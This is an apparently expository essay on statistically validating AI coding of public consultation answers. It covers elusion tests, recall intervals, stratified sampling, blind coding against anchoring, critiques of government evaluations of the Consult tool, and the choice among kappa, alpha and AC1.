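A run of answers with nothing new is weaker evidence that no themes remain than it seems. Suppose an official has not yet seen the complaint about paying twice and decides to stop after 20 answers in a row without a new theme. Any 20 random answers have a 54% chance of containing nobody who makes that complaint. Sixty in a row would be better, but the chance is still 16%. The official also decides when to stop by looking at the results, and anyone who reads for long enough will find such a run. It would be safer to test whether new themes have run out on a fresh random batch whose size the official fixes beforehand. If 100 further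 answers contain no new theme, then by the rule of three, fewer than about 3% of the remaining answers contain one.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It estimates the chance that the documents a legal search missed contain a topic absent from the documents it found. Even when the search found only half of the relevant documents, the estimated chance was under 5%, because any topic of reasonable size will usually appear in the half that was found. This result should hold when a search misses documents more or less regardless of their topic. It is less reassuring for an AI that files every complaint about paying twice under "fares too high", because that error keeps the whole topic out of the list.

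Readers can make the same mistake as the AI. An official who starts from the AI's fifteen themes may read "I pay twice because I have to change at the hospital", decide that it fits "fares too high" well enough, and move on. The official would then miss a theme that was in the sample, and a larger sample would not help. Some themes also never appear in a single answer. An analyst connected many answers to reach the idea that older passengers see the bus as their independence, so no count of answers could have told the analyst when to stop.

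### Rare codes and the elusion test

Once the list of themes is settled, the authority can check how well the AI applied each code. Rare codes are hard to check. Suppose one code covers people who say the changes would make them miss medical appointments, and the AI gives it to 400 of the 20,000 answers. A random sample of 500 answers would include only about ten of those 400, too few to judge precision. The authority can instead draw two random samples, one from the answers the AI gave the code and one from the rest.

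Lawyers have used this approach for years. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, and software now helps sort collections that can run to millions of files. Lawyers then read a random sample of the discarded documents to find out what the sorting missed. They call the share of discarded documents that are relevant elusion, and the check an elusion test. Sidley, a law firm, describes typical samples of 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Courts sometimes require the test. In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, a federal court in Illinois ordered Deal Genius to sample the emails it had set aside, hand over any relevant ones it found, and disclose the sizes of the pile and the sample, according to the decision published by FindLaw.

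Suppose the transport authority checks 200 of the AI's 400 positives and finds that 160 are right. It also checks 300 of the 19,600 negatives and finds three people who did say they would miss medical appointments.

- Correct codes: 160/200 × 400 = 320 answers
- Missed answers: 3/300 × 19,600 = 196 answers
- Recall: 320 / (320 + 196) = 62%

Two shortcuts give a badly wrong estimate of recall here. The first is to assume that if only 1% of the negatives were wrong, recall must be 99%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, call this a common error among lawyers. (Three of the five work for Relativity, a company that sells document review software.) The 1% is the elusion rate, a share of the discarded documents, whereas recall is a share of the relevant ones. When the discard pile is huge, even a tiny elusion rate can mean many missed documents. The second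 shortcut is to pool the two samples and calculate recall as 98%, because the AI found 160 of the 163 deserving answers. This gives the misses too little weight, since each negative in the sample stands for about 65 answers in the corpus and each positive for only two.

The 62% recall estimate is itself very uncertain. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, using the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval. In the corpus, that means between 41 and 567 missed answers, so recall could be anywhere from 36% to 89%. The textbook formula for a margin of error does worse, because it gives a range from −0.1% to 2.1%, and an error rate cannot be negative. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) tested formulas of this type for recall, found that in many circumstances their intervals miss the true value too often, and recommended a simulation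 method instead.

Almost all of the uncertainty about recall comes from the negatives. Uncertainty about precision alone would move recall only between 60% and 64%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a cautious limit from each sample. With their method, the authority can say with 95% confidence that recall is at least 34%. To estimate recall much more precisely, it would have to read many more negatives. If it checked 3,000 and found 30 missed answers, the range from the negatives would narrow to between 53% and 71%.

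Splitting the sample greatly improved the estimate of precision, which rests on 200 answers instead of ten, but hardly improved the estimate of recall. A simple random sample of 500 would contain about thirteen deserving answers, and if the AI had found eight of them, the interval for recall would run from 32% to 86%. Splitting helped so little here because the AI left 98% of the corpus unmarked, so a simple random sample consists almost entirely of unmarked answers anyway. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that sampling the unmarked passages directly saves more labels when they make up a smaller share of the corpus. If a tool marked 80% of a corpus, sampling the remaining fifth directly would take only about a fifth as many labels as a simple random sample to put the same limit on the missed passages.

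Lawyers get the same wide intervals. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents, about 2% of them relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, which puts recall at 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Ahmadia and colleagues say this width is unavoidable when relevant documents are so rare and doesn't indicate a careless review. That is fair, but a court might still object to a process that could have missed more than half of the relevant documents. The real uncertainty is also wider than the interval suggests, because their calculation treats the total of 10,000 relevant documents as known when it was itself estimated from a sample.

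*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses people in the industry of hiding how imprecise their recall estimates are by quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall. Many review programs offer to draw a sample of about 385 documents, with an advertised margin of plus or minus five points. To get that margin for recall, all 385 documents have to be relevant, as Ahmadia and colleagues explain. In a very large corpus where 2.6% of passages deserve a code, as in the bus example, finding that many would mean reading about 15,000 random passages. In an example from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reviewers check a sample of the usual size, 383 of 100,000 discarded documents, and find five relevant ones, so somewhere between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents remain in the pile.

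Small samples can also make the AI look better than it is. If the authority had checked only 50 negatives, it would have had a 60% chance of finding no missed answers and estimating recall at 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to keep samples small. Estimates can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's scenarios, the true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents marked positive and 100 marked negative average 31%. Anyone reporting recall for a rare code should therefore give the interval and, if the negative sample contained no missed passages, the upper limit on missed passages too.

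Some checkers skip the positives because they think the risk is in what the AI discarded. ACEDS warns that this assumes every document marked relevant was marked correctly. In the bus example, counting all 400 positives as correct would raise estimated recall from 62% to 67%, and the authority would believe that 400 people had mentioned medical appointments when 80 of them had not.

### Sampling subgroups and weighting back

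Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 answers are in languages other than English. The authority worries that the AI reads them badly, but a random sample of 400 would contain only about twenty of them. If all twenty were coded correctly, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 14%.

In a stratified sample, the authority divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It might check 200 answers in English and 200 from the smaller group in other languages. If it finds 10 errors in the English answers (5%) and 40 in the others (20%), it learns that the AI does much worse on the smaller group. A simple random sample would probably not have shown this clearly.

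The sample's error rate of 12.5% (50 of 400 answers) overstates the rate for the whole corpus, because half of the sampled answers are in languages other than English, compared with only 1,000 of the 20,000 in the corpus. Weighting back corrects for this by applying each stratum's error rate to its full size. The 20% error rate for the 1,000 answers in other languages gives 200 errors, and the 5% rate for the 19,000 English answers gives 950. The estimated total is 1,150 errors in 20,000 answers, or 5.75%. The recall calculation for the medical code used the same method, with the AI's positives and negatives as the two strata.

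Researchers can also sample each stratum in proportion to its size, which removes the need for weights but leaves few answers from small groups in the sample. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* recommends proportional sampling so that the validation sample mirrors the whole dataset, and suggests using the LLM's processing batches as strata if the corpus has no natural divisions. Sampling by batch is easy and could catch a fault that affected only one batch, such as an incompletely pasted prompt.

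Fang and colleagues advise stratifying the sample whenever the analyst plans to compare subgroups, and aiming for a balance of labels so that common categories don't dominate the evaluation. A balanced sample is useful for testing whether an AI can distinguish two codes, but its mix of passages differs from that of the corpus, so its estimates of precision and prevalence will be wrong for the corpus unless the analyst weights them.

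More strata mean more reading. A sample of 59 with no errors is enough to put the error rate below 5% in one group, but five language groups would need 59 each. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most legal reviews and would stratify only when there is a specific reason to expect a difference. There will often be such a reason in a consultation, because public bodies have to consider whether a change hurts particular groups.

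The authority could also use strata to look for missed answers, by searching the 19,600 negatives for words such as "hospital", "doctor" and "clinic" and checking those answers more heavily. This will probably find more of the people the AI overlooked, but it does little to limit how many remain. If 2,000 negatives contain one of the words, the authority still has to sample the other 17,600. Even if it checked 150 of those and found no misses, there could still be about 350 missed answers among them, from people who wrote "my dialysis" or "seeing the specialist".

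### Using a sample only once

These calculations all assume that nobody has used the sample to improve the AI's coding. If officials rewrite the prompt to fix errors they found in 300 answers, they can no longer use those answers to test it, just as they could not test the codebook on the 50 answers behind the repaired hardship entry. Fang and colleagues tell researchers to keep the test sample strictly apart from the examples in the prompt and from any training data. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari argue that even learning whether a system passed or failed compromises the sample for testing any later redesign. The officials can keep using the 300 answers to work on the prompt, but they need a new random sample for the next test.

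Drawing new samples repeatedly can mislead too. When the true error rate is 1%, a random sample of 300 contains no errors about one time in twenty. An official who keeps drawing samples has about a 40% chance of getting one without errors within ten attempts, even if nothing has improved. The authority should set the sample size and passing mark before anyone looks at the results, and its report should mention the samples that failed.

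## Coding the sample without seeing the AI's answer

An official at the transport authority is checking a random sample of 400 answers in a file that shows the AI's code beside each one. The AI has coded "I'll walk instead" as "hardship". The official thinks that perhaps this person really can't afford the bus, and leaves the code in place. The codebook excludes that answer from "hardship", and an official who hadn't seen the AI's code would probably have excluded it too.

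People's judgments drift toward the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. Psychologists call this anchoring. If coders see the AI's answers while checking them, anchoring makes the AI look more accurate than it is. Blind coding prevents this by hiding the AI's answers until the coders have recorded their own.

### How to code a sample blind

The coders first practice on answers outside the sample and fix the codebook as they go, as the two officials did with the hardship entry. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends that guidelines state whether coders should label attitudes a writer only implies. The study also found labels on whole sentences hard to judge, because it was unclear which words the coders had reacted to. Asking coders to highlight the words behind each code would solve that.

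Two coders then receive the 400 answers without the AI's codes, confidence scores or explanations. If the authority sampled the AI's positives and negatives separately, as it did for missed medical appointments, it needs to shuffle them together so that their order doesn't reveal the AI's codes.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports one blind check on its dataset of 42 million public comments about American federal regulations. An LLM had judged whether final rules borrowed wording from comments. The researchers shuffled together 51 cases that the LLM had labeled as borrowing and 19 that it had not, then hid the labels from the annotator. The annotator confirmed 80% of the 51, but also found borrowed wording in most of the 19. Without those 19, the check would have shown the LLM's false positives but not its misses.

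The coders must also work separately from each other, because seeing a colleague's answer can sway a coder just as seeing an AI's can. When the Department for Transport prepared its test data, two researchers separately coded 50 responses to one question and reached a kappa of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For two other questions, one researcher coded everything and the other reviewed a tenth of it, and kappa was 0.99. The questions differed, but 0.99 does not measure the agreement two independent coders would have reached.

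Where the coders disagree, they or a third person settle the code by consulting the codebook, still without seeing the AI's answer. The authority should also keep the original codes to measure agreement. With three or more coders, it can use a majority vote instead. A vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so an AI usually agrees with it more than with any one person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. The gain was larger on the transport department's lowest-scoring question, where the tool's kappa was 0.59 against the majority of three coders but 0.37 against the coders individually. Only the 0.37 is comparable with the coders' agreement with one another, which was 0.34.

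Once the reference codes are final, the officials can look at the AI's. They will want to recheck the disagreements, because some will be human errors. But if they correct the reference codes only where the AI disagreed, its score can only rise. In the earlier sample of 1,000 answers, the AI and the people disagreed about hardship on 140. Siding with the AI on 30 of those would raise its accuracy from 86% to 89%, while any answers that both had miscoded would still count as correct. The recheck would be fairer if the officials mixed in a random batch of the agreements and couldn't see who gave which code.

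### Separate answers for tuning and testing

The officials also need coded answers to improve the prompt, and they cannot use the same answers to test it. The authority could blind-code 600 answers and randomly set aside 400 of them before anyone tries a prompt. The officials can then consult the other 200 as often as they like, and run the finished prompt on the 400 once.

Suppose instead that they try twenty prompts on the same 100 answers and keep the best. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 86% and their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 92% by luck. Versions of one prompt make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the score would still overstate the AI's accuracy.

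The transport department used the same blind-coded questions to develop and evaluate its tool. It acknowledges that this risks "indirect overfitting" but hopes the variety of its datasets limits the problem. Its scores against the blind coding may therefore be somewhat too high. The department also had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models.

Some corpora contain many copies of the same campaign letter. The largest campaign that Spangher and colleagues found had produced about 98,000 nearly identical comments. If random assignment puts copies of one letter on both sides of the split, the officials will be testing the prompt on text they used to write it, so all copies should go on the same side.

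### What suggestions do to coders

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and community support, coded with 20 codes that community workers had written. Five people coded each excerpt, and each person worked under one condition. The control group saw no suggestions. Another group saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, and a third saw a similar list with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group received a form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

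| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4's codes that at least 3 of 5 people also gave** | 40% | 81–87% |
| **GPT-4's codes that at least 4 of 5 people also gave** | 24% | 56–65% |
| **GPT-4's codes that all 5 people also gave** | 8% | 28–38% |
| **GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's codes** | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |
| **Average time per excerpt** | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

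A researcher who used the assisted codes as a reference sample would have reported an F1 of 0.79 for a model that scored 0.47 against people working alone. For a code about trust in community organizations, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The counts changed too. Among the codes for people's personal reasons for their vaccine decisions, the control group used "basing decisions on data" least often, 4 times. People who saw the plain list used it 19 times, which tied it for second place. A health department planning a vaccination campaign could have misjudged what persuades people.

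The assisted groups were slower, but they also had to rate the suggestions for each excerpt, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Assisted coders reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, but they did not do significantly better on the comprehension questions hidden among the excerpts. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence of a good review.

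Some of the extra agreement may have been real improvement, because people choosing among 20 codes overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. The experiment had no trusted answers that could separate useful reminders from errors that people accepted. Either way, 0.79 does not measure GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 helped produce the codes it was scored against. When other crowdworkers saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to the same 0.79, although the two models' codes matched each other at only 0.62.

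Newer models have since replaced both. A current model would probably do better against people working alone, leaving less room for inflation. But Schroeder and colleagues measured an effect on people, who have no reason to defer less to a better model.

The size of the effect varies. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people judged which emotions and sentiments applied to 40 short texts while seeing a model's labels, and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers showed the labels for the next 160 texts. Anchoring may well have been weak for that task, but two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the coders worked from intuition, without definitions.

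Saving time is a poor reason to give up blind coding when people are checking only a sample. At the control group's 54 seconds per passage, each coder would need six hours to code 400 answers, while coding all 20,000 would take one person about 300 hours.

### Experts and warnings

Crowdworkers may defer to suggestions because they know little about the subject and have no stake in the result, but Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found in *The LLM Effect* that experts also defer. Four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and on another without them. Average kappa between the experts and GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and was higher with suggestions on all four interviews. GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44% to 71%. The rise was smaller than among the crowdworkers,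 but an error that large would still make a test useless.

These experts did save time, reading 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, not counting one expert whom interruptions slowed. The time saved may therefore depend on the task, or on how readily people accept the suggestions.

Experts who start from an AI's list of themes may also look less hard for others. In an earlier stage of the same study, two experts who had GPT-4's topic list produced a joint list of 12 topics, and two who worked without it produced 27. The two pairs read different interviews, which may explain part of the difference. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. The experts insisted on keeping one of those five, policing and surveillance, even though it took up little of the interviews.

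Telling reviewers to be skeptical may do little to reduce the AI's influence on them. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested a warning with six analysts who coded school improvement plans from Missouri. The analysts agreed with the AI 55% of the time when working alone, 73% when they saw its suggestions, and 71% when they saw the suggestions with a warning about anchoring. With six people, the two-point difference could easily be chance. The analysts also worked fastest after the warning, which doesn't suggest extra care, but they coded those documents last and may have had more practice by then. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, telling people that the tags came from AI didn't prevent the rise in agreement either.

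A second reviewer doesn't solve the problem if both reviewers see the AI's suggestions. In Akter and colleagues' study, average kappa between the analysts rose from 0.57 to 0.71 when they could see the AI's answers, because they were each agreeing with the AI. Discussion may help more. After all six analysts met, their final list of 13 topics included five that the AI had missed, such as attendance. But two of the six had drawn up their lists without the AI's suggestions, and the five topics may have come from them. At least one person should therefore read the texts without the AI's list before such a meeting.

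### Two sets of scores from the Department for Transport

The transport department tested its consultation tool in a blind test on eleven questions and in live pilots, where civil servants started from the tool's output and changed whatever they disagreed with. In the pilots, they reviewed the themes for 32 questions and the codes on 720 responses to seven questions.

| | Blind | AI's answer visible |
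|---|---|---|
| **Themes: recall** | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Themes: precision** | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| **Codes: recall** | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **Codes: precision** | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Codes: F1** | 0.75 | 0.93 |

For the codes, nearly all of the gap is in precision. On an average response, blind coders did not assign almost 30% of the codes the tool assigned, but reviewers who could see the tool's codes removed only about 4% of them. Anchoring would produce this pattern, because reviewers can leave a code in place without making a decision.

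The gap doesn't measure anchoring, though, because much else differed between the tests. The coding scores came from different questions. In the blind test the tool applied themes that people had written, while in the pilots it applied its own themes after people had edited them, which was probably easier. Crowdworkers coded eight of the eleven blind questions, and their mistakes would have lowered the tool's score, whereas the pilot reviewers included people who knew the policy area.

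The department also upgraded its models and methods between pilots, and thinks this explains why the themes scored better in the later ones. Six of the seven coding questions came from one of the later pilots, a consultation on booking driving tests. But the upgrades can't explain the whole gap in coding, because the tool's F1 was already 0.94 on the seventh question, which came from the first pilot, a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine.

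The consultation on the national transport strategy allows a closer comparison of theme recall. In the blind test, recall on three of its questions was 0.64, 0.78 and 0.82. In the live review of 19 questions, it was 0.84 overall, a gap of about nine points from the blind-test average, instead of fifteen. In the two later pilots, recall was 1.00 because reviewers added no main themes to any of the twelve questions. A live review can't show whether the tool's lists were complete or whether reviewers who began with those lists fitted every response into them.

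The evaluation warns that its live data carry a risk of anchoring bias, but it uses both those data and separately coded data to claim that the tool generally agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. On the Kharkiv question, kappa was 0.92 between the tool and a person and 0.75 between people, but the person compared with the tool had been correcting its codes. On the one question that the department's researchers coded separately, kappa was 0.60 between the tool and a researcher and 0.77 between the researchers. The eight questions coded by crowdworkers support the claim better, because none of the coders had seen the tool's answers, and on all eight it agreed with individual coders slightly more than they agreed with each other. The tool seems to do about as well as trained crowdworkers, but one question isn't enough to say how it compares with the department's researchers.

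### Why Consult's reviewers were not an independent baseline

The Incubator for AI ran a much larger test of Consult for the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers about disability and health benefits. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed Consult's codes for 1,000 answers to each of 17 questions, and the average F1 between the two reviewers was 0.710. In the second phase, each of the remaining 70,738 answers had one reviewer, and the F1 between Consult and the reviewer was 0.816. The evaluation concludes that Consult's coding is at least as good as a human process.

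The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because every reviewer started from Consult's codes. Two people who edit the same draft often each end up closer to the draft than to one another, even if the draft is poor. Suppose a tool miscodes 200 of 1,000 answers for one code, and two reviewers each correct a random 30% of the errors. Each reviewer would then differ from the tool on 60 answers and from the other reviewer on about 84.

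- Each reviewer changes 60 answers, so the tool and a reviewer agree on 940.
- Both reviewers correct 18 of the errors, and only one of them corrects another 84, so the reviewers agree with each other on 916.

The tool's true accuracy is 80%, but it appears to be 94% accurate and to beat the human baseline of about 92%. More generally, if each reviewer notices a share *q* of the tool's *E* errors, the tool differs from a reviewer on *qE* answers, while the reviewers differ from each other on 2*q*(1 − *q*)*E*. The second number is larger when *q* is below one half, so the tool looks better than people whenever they miss more than half of its errors. If reviewers sometimes also change a correct code by accident, the comparison favors the tool even more. Consult's reviewers may not have missed that many errors, but the published comparison would look much the same if they had.

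The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Clearer themes could have raised agreement between reviewers too. A smaller set of answers, submitted through a campaign, shows how much the phase can matter. When two people reviewed each campaign answer, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the 0.48 between them. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, it was about 0.86. The low first scores also show that people don't simply accept the answers they see, since the reviewers must have changed a great many of Consult's codes.

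The median review took 19 seconds. Many of the answers were short, and reviewers spent longer on the long ones, so this speed doesn't prove carelessness. Reviews of 10 to 20 seconds covered 33 words on average, which most people can read in under 10 seconds. That leaves time to glance over the codes already on the screen, but not to weigh every theme on the list.

To find out whether Consult matches people who code independently, the Incubator for AI would need to have two people code the same randomly chosen answers without seeing Consult's codes, and compare all three sets. A few hundred answers per question coded this way would be better evidence than another 70,000 reviews.

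### What visible-answer review is good for

Reviewing codes with the AI's answer visible is still a reasonable way to find and correct mistakes. Anchoring leads reviewers to miss errors much more often than it leads them to see errors that aren't there, so their corrections give a rough minimum for how often people would dispute the AI's codes. The benefits reviewers changed the codes on 27% of answers in the second phase, and people coding blind would probably have differed from Consult on more. If a quick review turns up many errors, the transport authority can revise its prompt right away without running a blind test. It still needs the blind test if the review turns up few, because reviewers may have missed others.

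The corrections also show which codes to fix. In an evaluation for the Scottish Government on the regulation of cosmetic procedures, the Incubator for AI found that corrections clustered on a few themes. For one question with ten themes, one theme accounted for 84 of 148 removals and another for 70 of 216 additions. Rewriting the definitions of those two themes might have prevented much of the disagreement.

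The Scottish reviewers also marked 793 answers as "Other", a label that Consult had used only 47 times. Some of these were slips, but others pointed to missing themes. The reviewers later found most of the missing themes in an earlier, longer list that Consult had produced, and thought they should have trusted the AI's original themes more. Reviewers who code a sample without seeing the AI's codes can still use its suggestions afterward.

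Anyone who publishes a review result should state beside it whether the reviewers could see the AI's answer. Spangher and colleagues report in their main text that people validated their model's labels with 95% accuracy. They explain in the appendix that the annotator saw each label and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided, which they call "not a blind re-annotation". Their blind checks covered different tasks and produced lower figures, 80% for borrowed wording and 87% for 52 pairs of claims.

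## Measuring agreement between the AI and people

One of the transport authority's codes, "no card", covers people who say they can pay only in cash. Officials blind-code a random sample of 1,000 answers and give 50 of them this code. The AI also gives it to 50, but only 25 answers get it from both.

| | People: no card | People: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: no card** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
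| **AI: other** | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The AI and the officials agree on 950 of the 1,000 answers, or 95%, but if the officials are right, the AI's recall and precision are both only 50%. Statisticians have proposed several measures of agreement that are supposed to prevent such misleadingly high results. For this table, their values range from 0.47 to 0.94.

### Four measures and what they assume about chance

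Percent agreement is the share of passages on which two coders make the same decision. It is calculated the same way as accuracy and does not correct for agreement by chance, so an AI that never used the "no card" code would also score 95%.

The other three measures correct for chance, and all have the form

coefficient = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ),

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Nobody can observe *A*ₑ directly. As Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, explain, it comes from a model of how coders would have assigned codes without any real agreement between them, and each measure uses a different model.

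Cohen's kappa assumes that each coder assigns the code at random, but at that coder's own usual rate. If the people use the code at rate *p*₁ and the AI at rate *p*₂, then *A*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Here that is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's decisions and calculates chance disagreement from random pairs drawn from that pool. Its usual formula is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no code, *D*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *M*/(*M* − 1), where *p* is the code's share of the pool and *M* is the number of decisions in it. With 2,000 decisions, *D*ₑ is 0.095 and alpha is also 0.47. For two coders, kappa and alpha are usually close unless the coders use the code at very different rates. Alpha also works with more than two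 coders, missing decisions, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same pooled share but sets *A*ₑ to 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5. For a yes-or-no code, this equals the chance disagreement in alpha, apart from alpha's small correction for sample size. In the example, AC1 is (0.95 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.94.

| Measure | Chance agreement | Result |
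|---|---|---|
| **Percent agreement** | Not considered | 95% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.905, from each coder's own rate | 0.47 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.905, from the pooled rate | 0.47 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.095, at most 0.5 for any code | 0.94 |

### The prevalence paradox

Suppose another code applies to half of the answers. The officials and the AI each give it to 500 answers, 475 of which are the same. They disagree on 50 answers, as before, but kappa is now 0.90. Kappa can therefore be low despite high agreement when a code is rare or applies to almost every passage. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox.

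Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored a sample of AI models on several attributes. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The second value should be undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero when both raters give every item the same score. The first is correct, because kappa is always zero when only one rater gives every item the same score. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) also reports zeros of this kind, for annotators who checked an AI's output and judged nearly all of it correct.

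A zero here means the sample can't show whether the raters would recognize an exception, not that they did badly. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes the statistician Kraemer and colleagues, who regard it as well known that high reliability is hard to achieve when subjects are very similar.

In the bus example, the drop in kappa also reflects a real difference in performance. The AI found 95% of the answers that should have received the common code but only 50% of those that should have received "no card". Fifty disagreements have a much larger effect when only 50 answers should receive a code than when 500 should.

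Kappa is lower for a rare code than for a common one even if the AI is equally good at both. Suppose the AI finds 90% of the answers that deserve a code and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. Kappa is 0.85 if half of the answers deserve the code and 0.61 if only 5% do. Only the prevalence differs, but an analyst who compares the two kappas might conclude that the definition of the rarer code needs work. The difference in prevalence still affects anyone who uses the AI's output, because precision, the share of marked answers that deserve the code, falls from 95% to 49%.

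### AC1's answer and its critics

Gwet argues that kappa calculates chance agreement wrongly. It treats all the coders' decisions as random, although officials usually leave an answer unmarked because it doesn't mention cards. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps its estimate of chance agreement low when one category dominates. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet calls it "paradox-resistant".

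The remedy makes AC1 nearly useless for judging an AI on a rare code. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when coders decide independently at random. If two people each picked 50 of the 1,000 answers at random, their AC1 would be about 0.90. If the AI never used the "no card" code, its AC1 would be 0.947, slightly higher than the 0.945 it gets for finding half of the answers that should have that code.

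Researchers publish such figures as evidence of quality. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports 95% average agreement between annotators, a kappa that suggests only moderate agreement, and an AC1 of 0.945, which it calls "nearly perfect". The "no card" example has the same agreement and AC1. The app-review annotators may have done much better than the AI in that example, but AC1 cannot show the difference. The label "nearly perfect" is also a mistake, because it comes from a scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale is inappropriate for AC1.

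Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each code and at least one alternative coefficient. If the authority chose afterward, it could pick the coefficient that gives 0.94 over the one that gives 0.47. Since the authority wants to know how well the AI performs, it should also publish precision and recall, which agreement coefficients can't replace.

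### Where the cut-offs come from

In 1977 the biostatisticians Landis and Koch labeled kappas up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that they admitted the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful. Other writers have since changed the labels. The Department for Transport notes that its tool's overall kappa of 0.71 in the blind test is "substantial" on one published scale and "moderate" on another. It credits the first scale to Cohen, although the labels are Landis and Koch's.

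Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* is stricter. It advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least .800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between .667 and .800. These thresholds are also conventions, and Krippendorff says the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

No single cut-off could suit every purpose, because agreement, like F1, does not show whether the AI counts too many or too few. The AI's kappa for "no card" is only "moderate", yet its count of 50 is exactly right because it missed as many answers as it wrongly added. For the hardship code in the earlier sample, kappa is 0.63, or "substantial", but the AI's count is 50% too high. An authority that used only codes with a kappa above 0.60 would therefore keep the inflated hardship count and discard the correct "no card" count. The "no card" code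 would still be a poor way to choose people to contact about a travel card, because the list would leave out some people and wrongly include others.

### A separate result for each code, with an interval

Like an average F1, an overall agreement score can hide a code that fails. Menzner and Leidner show that pooling the codes in an alpha-type measure amounts to averaging their separate coefficients with weights of 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers a code applies to. A code that applies to 30% of answers therefore counts about eleven times as much as one that applies to 2%. If nine codes that each apply to 30% of answers score 0.85, and a tenth that applies to 2% scores 0.10, the pooled score is still 0.84.

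Unused codes can inflate the score as well. Menzner and Leidner give the example of a drawing that resembles both a rabbit and a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it isn't a horse, so adding more animals to the list raises agreement. The same could happen to the authority. If two coders decide whether each of five codes applies to an answer, and they disagree about one code per answer, their agreement is 80%. After the authority adds fifteen codes that neither coder uses, it is 95%. If each of the original codes applies to 30% of answers and accounts for an equal share of the disagreement, pooled AC1 rises from 0.66 to 0.94. Pooled alpha stays at 0.52 because it gives no weight to codes that nobody uses.

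The transport department's overall kappa was 0.71, but the kappas for individual questions ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. On the question with the lowest kappa, the tool still matched the reference codes on 91% of decisions. Each question's kappa also combines many themes, so it can't show which themes the tool applies badly.

Results for individual codes are based on fewer relevant passages, so each needs an interval. For "no card", the approximate 95% interval is 0.35 to 0.60 for kappa and 36% to 64% for recall. With 400 answers instead of 1,000 and the same pattern of errors, the interval for kappa would be about 0.28 to 0.67, which covers three of Landis and Koch's labels.

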